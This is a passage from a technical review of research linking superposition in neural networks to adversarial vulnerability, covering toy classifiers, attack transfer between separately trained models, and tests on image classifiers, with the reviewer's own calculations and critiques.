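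Unlike the cosine test, this test could have failed, because a trained network with m = k doesn't have to weight its classes equally. If it gave one class 10% too much weight, it would misclassify some inputs near a tie, and small perturbations could push other inputs into the misclassified region. Finding no such errors suggests that the trained weights were well balanced.

Shi and colleagues point out a limitation of the control. It changes the width of the network relative to the number of classes, so it does not show how a network with more classes than dimensions would behave without overlaps. No such network can exist, since the directions have to overlap somewhere. The closest available comparisons keep the width fixed and add classes, as in the robust-accuracy experiments, or keep both fixed and change the arrangement of the directions.

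### Zero attacks and imperfect robust accuracy

The control seems to conflict with the fixed-width experiments, where robust accuracy at m = k was 98.7% and 92.0%. The networks may have misclassified some clean inputs, or some perturbations may have changed the input's true class, which robust accuracy allows but a successful attack does not. The observed losses are too small to fit the second explanation, since a perfect network scored that way would keep only about 72% accuracy at the same budget.

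Results in the earlier version also support this. For two classes in two dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues report 100% robust accuracy at budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, a perfect network scored against the original labels would reach at most 29% (own calculation), so the earlier scoring cannot have counted attacks that changed an input's true label as failures. Mistakes on clean inputs are still the more likely cause of the lost accuracy, although this is an inference.

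Another result in the earlier version shows that the scoring can also hide real attacks. With four classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy was 94.9% at a budget of 0.05 and 88.1% at 0.1, but rose to 99.4% at 0.5. True robustness cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Measured accuracy probably rose because the code checked the label only at the end of the attack, when the larger perturbation had already changed it. If so, the zero successes at m = k are more informative at small budgets than at large ones, where a slightly unbalanced network would also appear safe.

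### Holding one class apart

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced the direction of one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training, while the other classes remained in superposition. They then attacked inputs of one overlapping class to make the network predict another. The perturbations left the inputs of the perpendicular class unchanged, as in their example of an attack from class 5 to class 3, which did not change the inputs of class 1.

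The result follows from Corollary 1, since a class that overlaps with neither the source nor the target has an entry of zero in the attack vector. It is useful evidence because the protected and unprotected classes belong to the same network, with the same width, data and attack. A theory in which attackers exploit unused or arbitrary input directions would not explain why they avoid the protected class.

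The experiment would be stronger if it measured robustness as well as the shape of the perturbation. Suppose 30 classes share ten dimensions, and then one class gets a dimension to itself. The other 29 must share nine dimensions, so their F rises from 3 to 3.22. If they form a tight frame and the classes in question are nearly perpendicular, the perturbation needed to flip a decision between two of them is about 3.5% smaller than before, while the one needed to flip a decision between the protected class and one of the others is about 19% larger (own calculation). Finding both changes in trained networks would link the overlaps to vulnerability as well as to the pattern of the attack.

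### Same rank, different geometry

The evidence so far leaves open whether the attacks result from particular overlaps or from the bottleneck itself, which squeezes many inputs through few dimensions. The two hand-built models with three classes in two dimensions address this question because they have the same rank and differ only in the direction of class 3.

When class 3 lies halfway between classes 1 and 2, the best perturbation from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3 unchanged. When class 3 lies halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, it receives half of the perturbation's squared length and therefore causes half of the change in the margin. An experimenter could not predict this difference from knowing only that the network compresses three inputs into two dimensions.

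Superposition does not weaken every decision in these models. In the model where class 3 lies halfway between the other two, the margin between classes 1 and 2 equals the difference in their evidence, whatever the value of class 3, so a perturbation can make class 2 overtake class 1 only if it also makes the evidence for class 2 exceed the evidence for class 1. With evidence of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2, reducing the margin to zero takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.212. In the other model it takes 0.15, and the true label is still class 1 at that point (own calculation).

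Placing class 3 in the middle makes classes 1 and 2 harder to confuse with each other, but it leaves their boundaries with class 3 weak. On the same input, this model gives class 3 a logit of 0.636 and class 1 only 0.6, so it misclassifies the input without any attack.

Stevinson and colleagues constructed these models by hand, so they illustrate the algebra but do not show what training produces. Researchers could run a larger test by training many networks with the same numbers of classes and dimensions, picking a source and a target, and checking whether differences in the networks' overlaps predict differences in which classes the attacks change most. Tests of whether attacks transfer between separately trained networks use a similar idea.

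### Interference graphs in the autoencoder

The cosine test needs a decision between two classes, which an autoencoder does not make. Gorton and Lewis instead draw the network's geometry as a graph. Each feature is a node, and the thickness of the line between features i and j is the squared overlap (W_i · W_j)². For a given input, they highlight the interference that affects it.

In an ordinary network, a clean input activates a few features with little interference between them, while an adversarial input activates many overlapping features at once. In an adversarially trained network, clean and adversarial inputs look similar, and both involve only a few features. Gorton and Lewis conclude that attacks exploit the superposition geometry and that adversarial training reorganises it to prevent this.

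The graphs fit that account but are weaker evidence than the classifier controls. They show selected examples and compare adversarial inputs only with clean ones. A random perturbation of the same length would also change nearly all 100 inputs slightly. To show that the attack targets interference, the figure would need either a random perturbation for comparison or a measure of how well the signs of the changes match the signs of the overlaps.

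Squaring the overlaps removes their signs. In a pentagon, the squared overlap is 0.65 between non-neighbours, whose overlaps are negative, and 0.10 between neighbours, whose overlaps are positive. The thick lines therefore all represent negative overlaps, and an attacker who wants to fabricate a feature without using negative values has to use the weaker overlaps shown by the thin lines.

The contrast with the adversarially trained network is also hard to interpret, because that network stores fewer features. Dropped features have no lines in the graph, so its graph would look emptier even if the remaining features kept their arrangement. The paper's other graphs show similar geometries, which suggests that the remaining features did keep it.

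An equivalent of the Proposition 1 direction exists for the autoencoder (own derivation). If the error is the squared distance from the clean input, its gradient is proportional to

Σ e_i G_i, summed over the outputs i whose ReLUs are open

where e_i is the current error in output i and G_i is row i of the Gram matrix. An experimenter could compare attacks with this direction, but a high cosine would be open to the same objection as in the classifier, since the formula is just the gradient again.

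In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley report that feature combinations absent from the training data can interfere constructively in the direction of a chosen target feature. A network learns to handle the combinations it is trained on, so unfamiliar combinations are a natural place to look for attacks. The study supports the idea that many small overlaps can add up, but it is preliminary.

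### A checklist for alignment claims

Readers can check the following points to judge a claim that attacks follow the interference pattern. The numbers are this report's own calculations for a tight frame of unit vectors.

1. **Which attacks enter the average?** The paper should state how many attacks succeeded, how many the analysis discarded, and how much the cosine varies between single attacks. Inputs that the network misclassifies before the attack should not count.

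2. **Did the true label stay the same?** The code should recompute it at every step. A success under this rule is already evidence of interference when only the source and target classes are active.

3. **Do the norm and the clipping match the formula?** For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, a perfect max-norm attack has a cosine of only 0.73 with the L2 formula. A perfect L2 attack that cannot push inputs below zero may reach only 0.82. Low values like these would not count against the mechanism.

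4. **What is the baseline?** Random noise is too easy. Better comparisons are the best perturbation toward another wrong class and the perturbation that changes only the source and target inputs.

5. **How much of the perturbation falls on unrelated features?** Add up the squared changes to all inputs except those of the source and target classes, and divide by the squared length of the whole perturbation. The expected share for the best L2 attack is

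   1 − (1 − overlap)/F

This share is zero for perpendicular classes with F = 1, 72% for neighbouring classes in a pentagon, and 67% for perpendicular classes with F = 3. A share near zero in a crowded network would contradict the interference account, unless the source and target are antipodal partners.

6. **Do the unrelated changes have the right signs?** A large share is not enough, because random noise over 90 classes puts 98% of its squared length on unrelated inputs. The cosine should be recomputed with the source and target entries removed, since any network would show changes there. Stevinson and colleagues leave those two classes out when they analyse image classifiers.

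7. **Does the attack depend on the unrelated changes?** Reset the unrelated inputs to their original values and run the network again. With F = 3 and perpendicular classes, this removes two thirds of the movement in the margin. If the smallest sufficient budgets are spread evenly up to the full budget, about two thirds of the successful attacks should then fail.

8. **Does the result change when the overlaps change?** The same attack should find nothing when m = k, and should leave a perpendicular class alone. Networks of the same size with different arrangements should produce different perturbations. A claim that rests on the cosine alone has not tested any of this.

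## Attacks that transfer between separately trained models

An attack made for one neural network often works on another trained separately. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition could arguably predict this, if the correlations between features in the data largely determine how a network arranges its features. Transfer also provides a further test of the interference account. If the overlaps between feature directions determine the best attack, two networks should share their attacks when their overlaps are the same, and mostly should not when their overlaps differ.

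This test is harder to pass than the cosine test because an attack on one network need not match the formula for a different network.

### Rotating every direction at once

Two networks trained from different random weights never end up with the same matrices. Part of the difference is harmless, because rotating all the directions in the hidden space together changes none of the angles between them. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that Q^T Q is the identity. Proposition 2 of Stevinson and colleagues covers two networks whose encoder and decoder directions differ only by the same Q. The best perturbation from class s to class t in the second network is proportional to

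(Q W_e)^T (Q w_t − Q w_s) = W_e^T Q^T Q (w_t − w_s) = W_e^T (w_t − w_s)

which is the best perturbation in the first. The same cancellation happens in every logit, so the two networks give identical answers on all inputs and share every attack, not only the best one.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a more general version in which Q can be any invertible matrix, as long as the readout undoes its effect on the hidden state. They also show that attacks on the hidden state behave differently. If Q is a random rotation in m dimensions, a change to the hidden state that was optimal for the first network has no effect on the second on average. Its typical effect is 1/√m of the original, with either sign, which is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.18 for 30. A transfer test therefore has to perturb the inputs.

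By the same result, equal angles are sufficient for sharing attacks but not necessary. Suppose one network stores five classes as a pentagon, and a second is identical except that its encoder is stretched by a factor of two along one axis and its decoder is shrunk by the same factor. The two networks compute the same function, but in the second, a class on that axis and its neighbour have a cosine of 0.55 in the encoder and 0.16 in the decoder, compared with 0.31 in both for the first (own calculation). Trained argmax classifiers rarely differ in this way because their encoder and decoder directions nearly coincide.

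### What the proposition leaves out

Real networks match only roughly, and the proposition gives no bound on how much mismatch an attack can tolerate. For linear networks, an attack of length ε computed on the first network makes the second rank the target above the source exactly when the cosine between the two networks' attack vectors is at least the second network's smallest sufficient budget divided by ε. If that smallest budget is ε/2, the attack still transfers when the two vectors are up to 60 degrees apart.

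For an attack to transfer, the order of the classes around the shape also has to match. Suppose one pentagon classifier has its classes in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and another has them in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Both have the same F and the same gain for every class, but the first network's best attack from class 0 to class 1 does not move the second network's hidden state, because the changes that make up the attack cancel exactly there (own calculation).

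### Three ways for classes to fire together

To control how alike separately trained networks become, Stevinson and colleagues trained argmax classifiers on three kinds of data:

- **Independent.** Each input is on or off regardless of the others.
- **Paired.** Each input of one class has a partner in another class, and when one is on, so is the other.
- **Cyclic** (they call it global). Each sample has a random phase, a position on a circle on which the classes sit in order. Classes near each other on the circle often fire together, and distant ones rarely do.

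To illustrate the third kind, suppose class c fires with probability p(1 + cos(φ − 2πc/k)), where φ is the phase. With six classes (k = 6), neighbouring classes then fire together 2.5 times as often as opposite classes (own calculation).

They trained ten networks for each condition and size, which gives 45 pairs of seeds. For each network they listed the cosines between every two class directions, 15 numbers for six classes and 4,005 for 90. The geometric similarity of two networks is the Pearson correlation between their lists. Rotating a network leaves its list unchanged, but swapping two labels does not. The two pentagons above would have a similarity of −1.

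| Data | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 in 10 | 90 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Paired | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |
| Cyclic | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |

Attack transfer rose in the same order, from 5% with independent data to 33% with paired data and 98% with cyclic data. In the earlier version of the paper, which used seven classes in two dimensions and 25 pairs of seeds, the rates were 18% ± 9%, 32% ± 20% and 94% ± 12%.

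Stevinson and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that avoids interference. Features that often fire together cause the most interference, so training arranges them to interfere as little as possible. With independent data, many arrangements are equally good, and training reaches a different one from each seed. Paired data fix the position of each class relative to its partner, and cyclic data fix the whole arrangement except its rotation.

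Six evenly spaced classes can go around a circle in 60 orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same order. Requiring partners to be adjacent leaves eight orders, and requiring the order to follow the cycle leaves one (own count).

### How much the transfer rates prove

The low transfer rate for independent data is the most informative of the three. In the earlier version, all the networks had more than 95% clean accuracy, so they agreed on nearly all ordinary inputs, yet most attacks on one network had no effect on another. The attacks must therefore depend on something that differs between seeds. High transfer on cyclic data is less surprising, because networks that compute nearly the same function make the same mistakes, whatever the cause.

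Even without superposition, transfer can depend on what a network has learned. In the earlier version, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo P. These networks stored their features at right angles, as waves of a few frequencies, and the attacks disturbed those frequencies. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies. Transfer rates alone therefore cannot establish that interference is the mechanism, so the comparison with the overlaps is needed.

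Independent data treat all classes alike, so the similarity scores between two unrelated networks should average zero. The measured average is 0.17, with a spread of only 0.01 for 90 classes. Something must therefore distinguish the class labels in the same way across seeds, perhaps shared training samples or starting weights. The cause is worth identifying in any replication, because it could also raise the transfer rates.

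The score for paired data drops from 0.47 to 0.25 partly because partners account for a smaller share of the cosines when there are more classes. They account for three of the 15 cosines with six classes but only 45 of 4,005 with 90, so whether the networks agree about them barely affects the score. The 45 pairs of seeds also come from only ten networks, so a t-test that treats them as independent overstates the significance.

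The conditions differ in their test inputs as well as their geometry. Correlated data make more classes compete on the same input, which narrows the margins and makes every attack easier, including transferred ones. A better control would train some networks on the cycle 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others on a scrambled cycle. The margins would be equally narrow in both groups, but attacks should transfer well only within a group.

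### An independent replication

Second Look Research, which independently replicates published work under Zephaniah Roe's supervision, has repeated the work of Stevinson and colleagues. On the toy classifier, the group reproduced all three main claims: PGD attacks match the formula, robustness falls as superposition rises, and attacks transfer between networks whose geometry has converged. It released the project's image models as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*.

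Their PGD attacks had a cosine of 1.00 with the Proposition 1 direction at all three network sizes, compared with 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92 in the paper. They think the values differ because their search continued after the first changed prediction, while the original stopped there. They also measured a harder baseline, random directions that happened to succeed, which had average cosines of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for 6, 30 and 90 classes. Success alone therefore accounts for much of the alignment in the smallest network.

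As expected, the attack perturbations also matched the formula in networks with as many dimensions as classes, but they did not produce adversarial examples there.

The robust accuracies fell with superposition, but their sizes differ from the published ones.

| Classes per dimension | Paper, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Paper, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
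| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators attribute the higher numbers at m = 2 to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000) and the lower numbers at m = 5 to a stronger attack. Their code used random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which the paper describes but its released code lacks. When the replicators ran the released code for two classes per dimension at m = 5, they got 97.0%, compared with 70.5% from their own version.

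These results weaken the claim that a wider network is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. In the replication, the wider network does 9 points worse at two classes per dimension, equally well at three, and 11 points better at four. The apparent advantage of width in the original table was probably due largely to a weak attack.

The replicators found the same trend in geometric similarity and transfer across the three data conditions, although the sizes differed for paired and cyclic data because of different parameter choices. They disagreed with the paper about the effect of correlated features.

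### When correlated features collapse

In the replicators' networks, the directions for classes that often fired together tilted towards each other. The replicators studied this by varying the probability that one class in a pair fires when the other does. At the tightest bottleneck, the paired directions moved closer as this probability rose, until the three pairs had merged into roughly three directions. With more dimensions, paired directions stayed nearly perpendicular or pointed away from each other at every probability.

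Elhage and colleagues had seen both behaviours in autoencoders. With two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the features in each pair were perpendicular. With three pairs, this arrangement no longer fit, and the features in each pair lay side by side. In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, and the interference was between the sets.

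Partner features that sit side by side can merge completely. A network with room for only one number per pair does best to store the sum of the two features, which is their first principal component (the direction in which they vary most), and ignore their difference. If two features always fire together with independent values between 0 and 1, the mean square of their sum is seven times that of their difference, so dropping the difference adds little error (own calculation). In Elhage and colleagues' experiment with three pairs, none merged when features were active on at most 5% of inputs. One pair merged when features were active on about 5% to 15% of inputs, two at 15% to 20%, and all three above 25%.

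Collapse can harm a classifier more, because it must distinguish between the two partners to give the correct answer. It can still do so if the partners remain slightly apart, but by the budget formula for two active classes, the decision between them becomes very fragile. If three pairs sit 120 degrees apart and the partners in each are 20 degrees apart, confusing two partners takes about a third of the budget needed to confuse neighbours in a regular hexagon (own calculation).

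### Correlations that help

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, explains why training would place correlated features close together. It argues that interference can be constructive. If two features usually occur together, one being active is evidence for the other, and a positive overlap adds that evidence to the other's readout.

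Autoencoders trained to compress 10,000 word indicators from Wikipedia text reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when they appeared alone, but much better among related words. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of validation samples containing it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false signal.

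The most useful experiment for predicting transfer used 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. An autoencoder with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle that matched the cyclic structure of the data. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as antipodal pairs, and with 12 it made them perpendicular. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours the circular arrangement, because projecting the features onto m principal components gives the weight matrix W a squared norm of only m, while storing all 12 at unit length gives it a squared norm of 12.

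Prieto and colleagues also explain why collapse looked destructive in the feature pairs that Elhage and colleagues studied. No small set of directions captured most of the variation in those data, so a network that kept only the largest components made the members of each pair indistinguishable. The cyclic data had such directions, and nearby features could overlap without becoming identical.

Interference avoidance therefore only partly explains how the toy classifiers arrange features. Correlated features move apart when there is room, but at a tight bottleneck they can share a direction, either because the overlap helps or because no better direction is available.

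### Which attacks should transfer

Both accounts predict that stronger correlations make networks more alike, so the rise from 5% to 98% is consistent with either. They differ on which class pairs are most vulnerable. If partners are kept apart, an attack should rarely confuse them, but if they have nearly collapsed together, the decision between them takes the smallest perturbation to flip.

Attacks between nearly collapsed partners may also fail to transfer, even between networks with a high similarity score. For example, two networks can both have the three pairs described above, with 20 degrees between partners, but with the positions of the second and third pairs swapped in the second network. Their geometric similarity is 0.80. The best attack from the first pair to the second has a cosine of 0.88 between the two networks, so it should transfer well. The best attack from one member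 of the first pair to the other has a cosine of −0.94, so using it on the second network strengthens the correct answer (all own calculations).

The direction separating two close partners is nearly perpendicular to both of them, so an attack along it works mostly through the other four classes. The sign of each change depends on which side of the pair that class lies on. The similarity score depends mostly on the large cosines between partners, which the two networks share.

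An untargeted attack changes the prediction to whichever class requires the smallest perturbation, which here is the original class's partner. Its transfer rate could therefore be low even between networks that look alike, while a targeted attack on a class from another pair transfers reliably. Transfer experiments on correlated data should report the two cases separately and compare attack vectors directly, since a single similarity score averages over both cases.

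The results of Prieto and colleagues also suggest that attacks should transfer less well between networks of different widths, even when they are trained on the same data. A network that arranges 12 cyclic features in a circle has different overlaps from one that stores them as antipodal pairs. Some groups of features in a network may also keep the same geometry across seeds while others do not. In the text autoencoders, the months of the year became nearly perpendicular at a width where the Roman numerals still formed an ordered structure. No published work has tested either prediction in the toy classifiers, although both tests need only networks that train in minutes.

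## Testing the mechanism in image classifiers

In the toy classifier, each input number is evidence for one class, so one can compute how much each class contributes to an attack. The pixels of a photograph don't correspond to classes in this way, and many nonlinear layers lie between them and the output. Stevinson and colleagues therefore applied their test to the last step of an image classifier, where the weights still give one direction per class.

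### Two profiles of one attack

Most of their networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly combine information across them. They trained these networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They inserted a linear layer before the classification head to compress the network's 384-number description of an image into a vector h with m entries. The head, a matrix with one row w_c per class, then computes the logit z_c = w_c · h. They set the width m to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 times the number of classes k, which is 2, 3, 5 or 10 for CIFAR-10, and trained five networks at each width.

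The attacks used PGD with a max-norm budget of 2/255, so no colour value could change by more than two steps on the 8-bit scale. Because no formula gives the true label of a photograph, the evaluation assumes that such a small change leaves the label intact and counts any change of prediction as a success.

For each successful perturbation δ, from source class s to target class t, they computed two lists with one entry per class:

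1. **Input profile.** Let g_c be the gradient of class c's logit with respect to the pixels. The entry for class c is g_c · δ, an estimate of how far the perturbation pushes that logit.
2. **Latent profile.** The entry for class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the head weights. It is the quantity in Corollary 1.

They then removed the source and target entries, because any successful attack moves those two in the expected direction, and computed the Pearson correlation between the remaining entries of the two lists. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, as the overlaps predicted.

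### Correlations at four widths

The table gives the average correlation at each width. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer combines patches using only fully connected layers.

| Network and data | m/k = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
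| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

(The paper's results table lists STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, among the vision transformers. According to the appendix the network was a ResNet-50, because 5,000 labelled images are too few to train the transformer.)

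The correlation falls in every row as the layer widens. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this. The narrowest transformer on CIFAR-10 is much less accurate than the widest, but ResNet-50's correlations also fall, even though its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width.

The trend also holds at larger budgets on CIFAR-10, though it weakens. At 8/255, the transformer's correlations range from 0.78 at the narrowest width to 0.30 at the widest. One likely reason is that the input profile uses gradients at the clean image, which describe the network less accurately as the perturbation grows.

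The CIFAR-100 correlations are lower partly because the same ratio m/k produces smaller overlaps in a larger space. The minimum root-mean-square overlap, which tight frames achieve, is 0.67 for ten classes in two dimensions and 0.20 for 100 classes in 20 dimensions (own calculation).

### What the correlation measures

Both profiles are the head matrix applied to a vector with m entries, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. Then g_c = J^T w_c, and the two entries for class c are

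input profile: w_c · (Jδ)

latent profile: w_c · (w_t − w_s)

To first order, the attack shifts the hidden state by Jδ, so the correlation is high when this shift points roughly along w_t − w_s. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to J^T (w_t − w_s) and moves the hidden state along J J^T (w_t − w_s). In a toy classifier with a tight frame, J J^T is a multiple of the identity, so this direction matches w_t − w_s exactly. Nothing guarantees such a match in a deep network, so the high correlations there indicate that the layers before the head let an attacker push the hidden state about equally easily in most directions.

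However, some of the correlation would arise in a narrow layer even if the hidden state moved in a random direction with some component toward the target. The average cosine between the shift and w_t − w_s would then be 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.26 in ten, 0.18 in 20 and 0.08 in 100. When the class directions are spread evenly, the profile correlation over all classes equals this cosine. Leaving out the source and target raises the two-dimensional value to about 0.69 for neighbouring classes (all own calculations).

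The published tables do not include this baseline. The vision transformer's 0.89 on CIFAR-10 is about 0.2 above chance, and its 0.61 on CIFAR-100 is about 0.4 above. The CIFAR-100 series is therefore the stronger evidence despite its lower numbers, although the comparison is rough because trained class directions are not spread perfectly evenly.

The correlation on CIFAR-10 at m = k is only 0.16, mainly because the remaining latent profile has almost no pattern to correlate with. The mean absolute overlap between class directions there is 0.12. Ten directions at equal angles to each other have overlaps of −0.11, so the trained heads are probably close to that arrangement. If they matched it exactly, every other class would overlap equally with the source and the target, and the remaining profile would be all zeros. With 100 classes in 100 dimensions, equal angles would give a mean absolute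 overlap of 0.01, but the measured value is 0.06. Some classes still overlap more than the width requires, and the correlation stays at 0.34.

Unrelated classes also play a different role here than in the toy model, where changing their inputs moves the margin. In an image classifier, the entry for horse is a change in an output. The margin between truck and car depends only on their two logits, so the change in the horse logit is a side effect of the hidden shift and contributes nothing to the attack.

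### Weight decay without a narrow layer

Few practical classifiers have a two-dimensional layer before the output. To test whether the effect depends on such a layer, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without one and increased the weight decay, which tends to make a network use fewer directions. They estimated the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the representation.

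| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Profile correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.79 although the representation has 384 entries throughout. It rises most steeply as the effective dimension falls from 10 to 8. Ten directions at equal angles need nine dimensions, so below nine some classes have to overlap more than others, and a pattern appears in the latent profile. This explanation is only rough, since the effective dimension also counts variation among images of the same class.

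The number of dimensions does not fully explain the correlation either. It was 0.16 with a narrow layer of ten dimensions, but 0.40 with an effective dimension of ten. Weight decay may therefore change the class directions, or the layers before them, in ways that the number of dimensions does not capture.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may make networks vulnerable to attack. The weight-decay sweep does not test this, because it records the shape of the attacks and not how often they succeed. Anyone repeating it should report clean and adversarial accuracy at each weight decay.

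### Adversarial accuracy barely moves

Stevinson and colleagues measured the vulnerability to attack of the vision transformers with a narrow layer, on CIFAR-10 and at the same budget of 2/255. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, to the test images. We calculated the last two columns of the table by dividing the accuracy under attack or corruption by the clean accuracy.

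| m/k | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Adversarial ÷ clean | Corruption ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 20% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 16% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 15% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 15% | 87% |

They use this result to answer the objection that narrowing a layer makes the network fragile simply by weakening it. If so, they argue, corruption accuracy and adversarial accuracy would fall together as the layer narrows. Instead, corruption accuracy falls with clean accuracy, while adversarial accuracy stays low at every width. They interpret this as evidence of a targeted geometric mechanism rather than a general loss of capacity.

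The first half of this argument holds: the narrowest network has lost a third of its clean accuracy, yet attacks do not defeat a larger share of the images it classifies correctly. The contrast with corruptions is weaker than it looks, because robustness to both attacks and corruptions is nearly constant across the widths when measured relative to clean accuracy.

The second half does not follow, because the same results are evidence against overlap in the head as the cause. From the widest network to the narrowest, the mean absolute overlap between class directions rises from 0.12 to about 0.6, and the profile correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.89. Yet adversarial accuracy changes by only 2.3 points, and the narrowest network keeps a slightly larger share of its correct answers under attack. In contrast, robust accuracy in the toy classifier with two hidden dimensions collapsed as the classes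 became more crowded.

The image classifiers differ most clearly from the toy classifier at the largest width, where there are as many dimensions as classes (m = k). Attacks never succeeded on the toy classifier at this width, but the image classifier misclassifies 86% of the images under attack. This suggests that overlap between class directions predicts which other classes move under attack and in which direction, but not how vulnerable the model is.

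The difference probably comes from what the attacker can change. In the toy task, an attacker can fool the network only through overlaps between features. In an image classifier, small pixel changes can directly weaken the truck signal and strengthen the car signal in the earlier layers, regardless of the head's structure. Stevinson and colleagues write that attacks find whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. The earlier layers may well contain superposition too, but measurements on the head cannot show it.

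The table doesn't fully rule out an effect of the head. Attacks with a budget of 2/255 fool these networks so often that moderate differences between them could be hidden, so the smallest perturbation that fools each network on each image would be a more sensitive measure. The table also gives adversarial accuracy only for vision transformers on CIFAR-10, while the tables for ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer give only clean accuracy. ResNet-50 would be the better test because its clean accuracy hardly depends on the width.

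### Where the class arrangement comes from

The transformers trained from scratch arranged their classes similarly in every run. For CIFAR-10 at the narrowest width, the overlaps correlated at 0.99 between networks with different seeds. The mean absolute overlap was 0.61, the same as for ten directions spaced evenly around a circle, and ten classes can be ordered around a circle in 181,440 ways if rotations and reflections count as the same (own calculations). Classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, ended up near each other.

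In the toy model, the arrangement of classes depended on which ones were often active together. Photographs in CIFAR-10 have one label each, so classes never occur together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the network instead puts classes close together when it has trouble telling them apart.

To test this, they took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images from ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and applied the same narrow-layer procedure. The classes were again about equally spaced, but their order varied randomly between initialisations. Accuracy was close to 100%, so there were hardly any confusions between classes to determine the order.

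This limits how far the toy result on transfer applies, since practitioners commonly fine-tune pretrained models. If the head arrangement varies at random between two such models, any transfer of attacks must come from the layers they share. The overlaps need not shrink, since ten evenly spaced directions in a plane overlap by the same amounts in any order. Stevinson and colleagues report no profile correlations for the fine-tuned networks, so it is unclear whether attacks on them still follow the overlaps.

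### Counting active features in ResNet18

Head weights describe only the last layer. To look for superposition in earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a few active features, on the four main stages of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. They then counted how many features were active on clean and attacked ImageNet images.

Gorton and Lewis expected PGD to increase the number of active features, because an attacker who exploits interference would activate many features slightly. In the corrected version of their paper, PGD raises the number by 23% to 39% in the earlier stages, and from 126 on clean images to 351 in the last stage. The correction, made in September 2025, fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the effect accumulates with depth.

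A one-step gradient attack, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, gives a count of only 128 active features in the last stage. Something particular to the iterated attack, PGD, therefore multiplies the active features there. It could be interference, but PGD may also push activations further from those in the autoencoder's training data, so that the autoencoder needs more features to describe them. The published counts do not include a minimal control, such as images with random noise of the same size.

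A preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on a different model, a vision transformer, bears on this worry. They replaced the model's activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, one layer at a time, while it processed attacked images. The attacks still worked almost every time at layers 2, 5 and 8, and 89% of the time at layer 11. The autoencoders therefore kept most of what made the attacks succeed, even though attacked images are unlike their training data.

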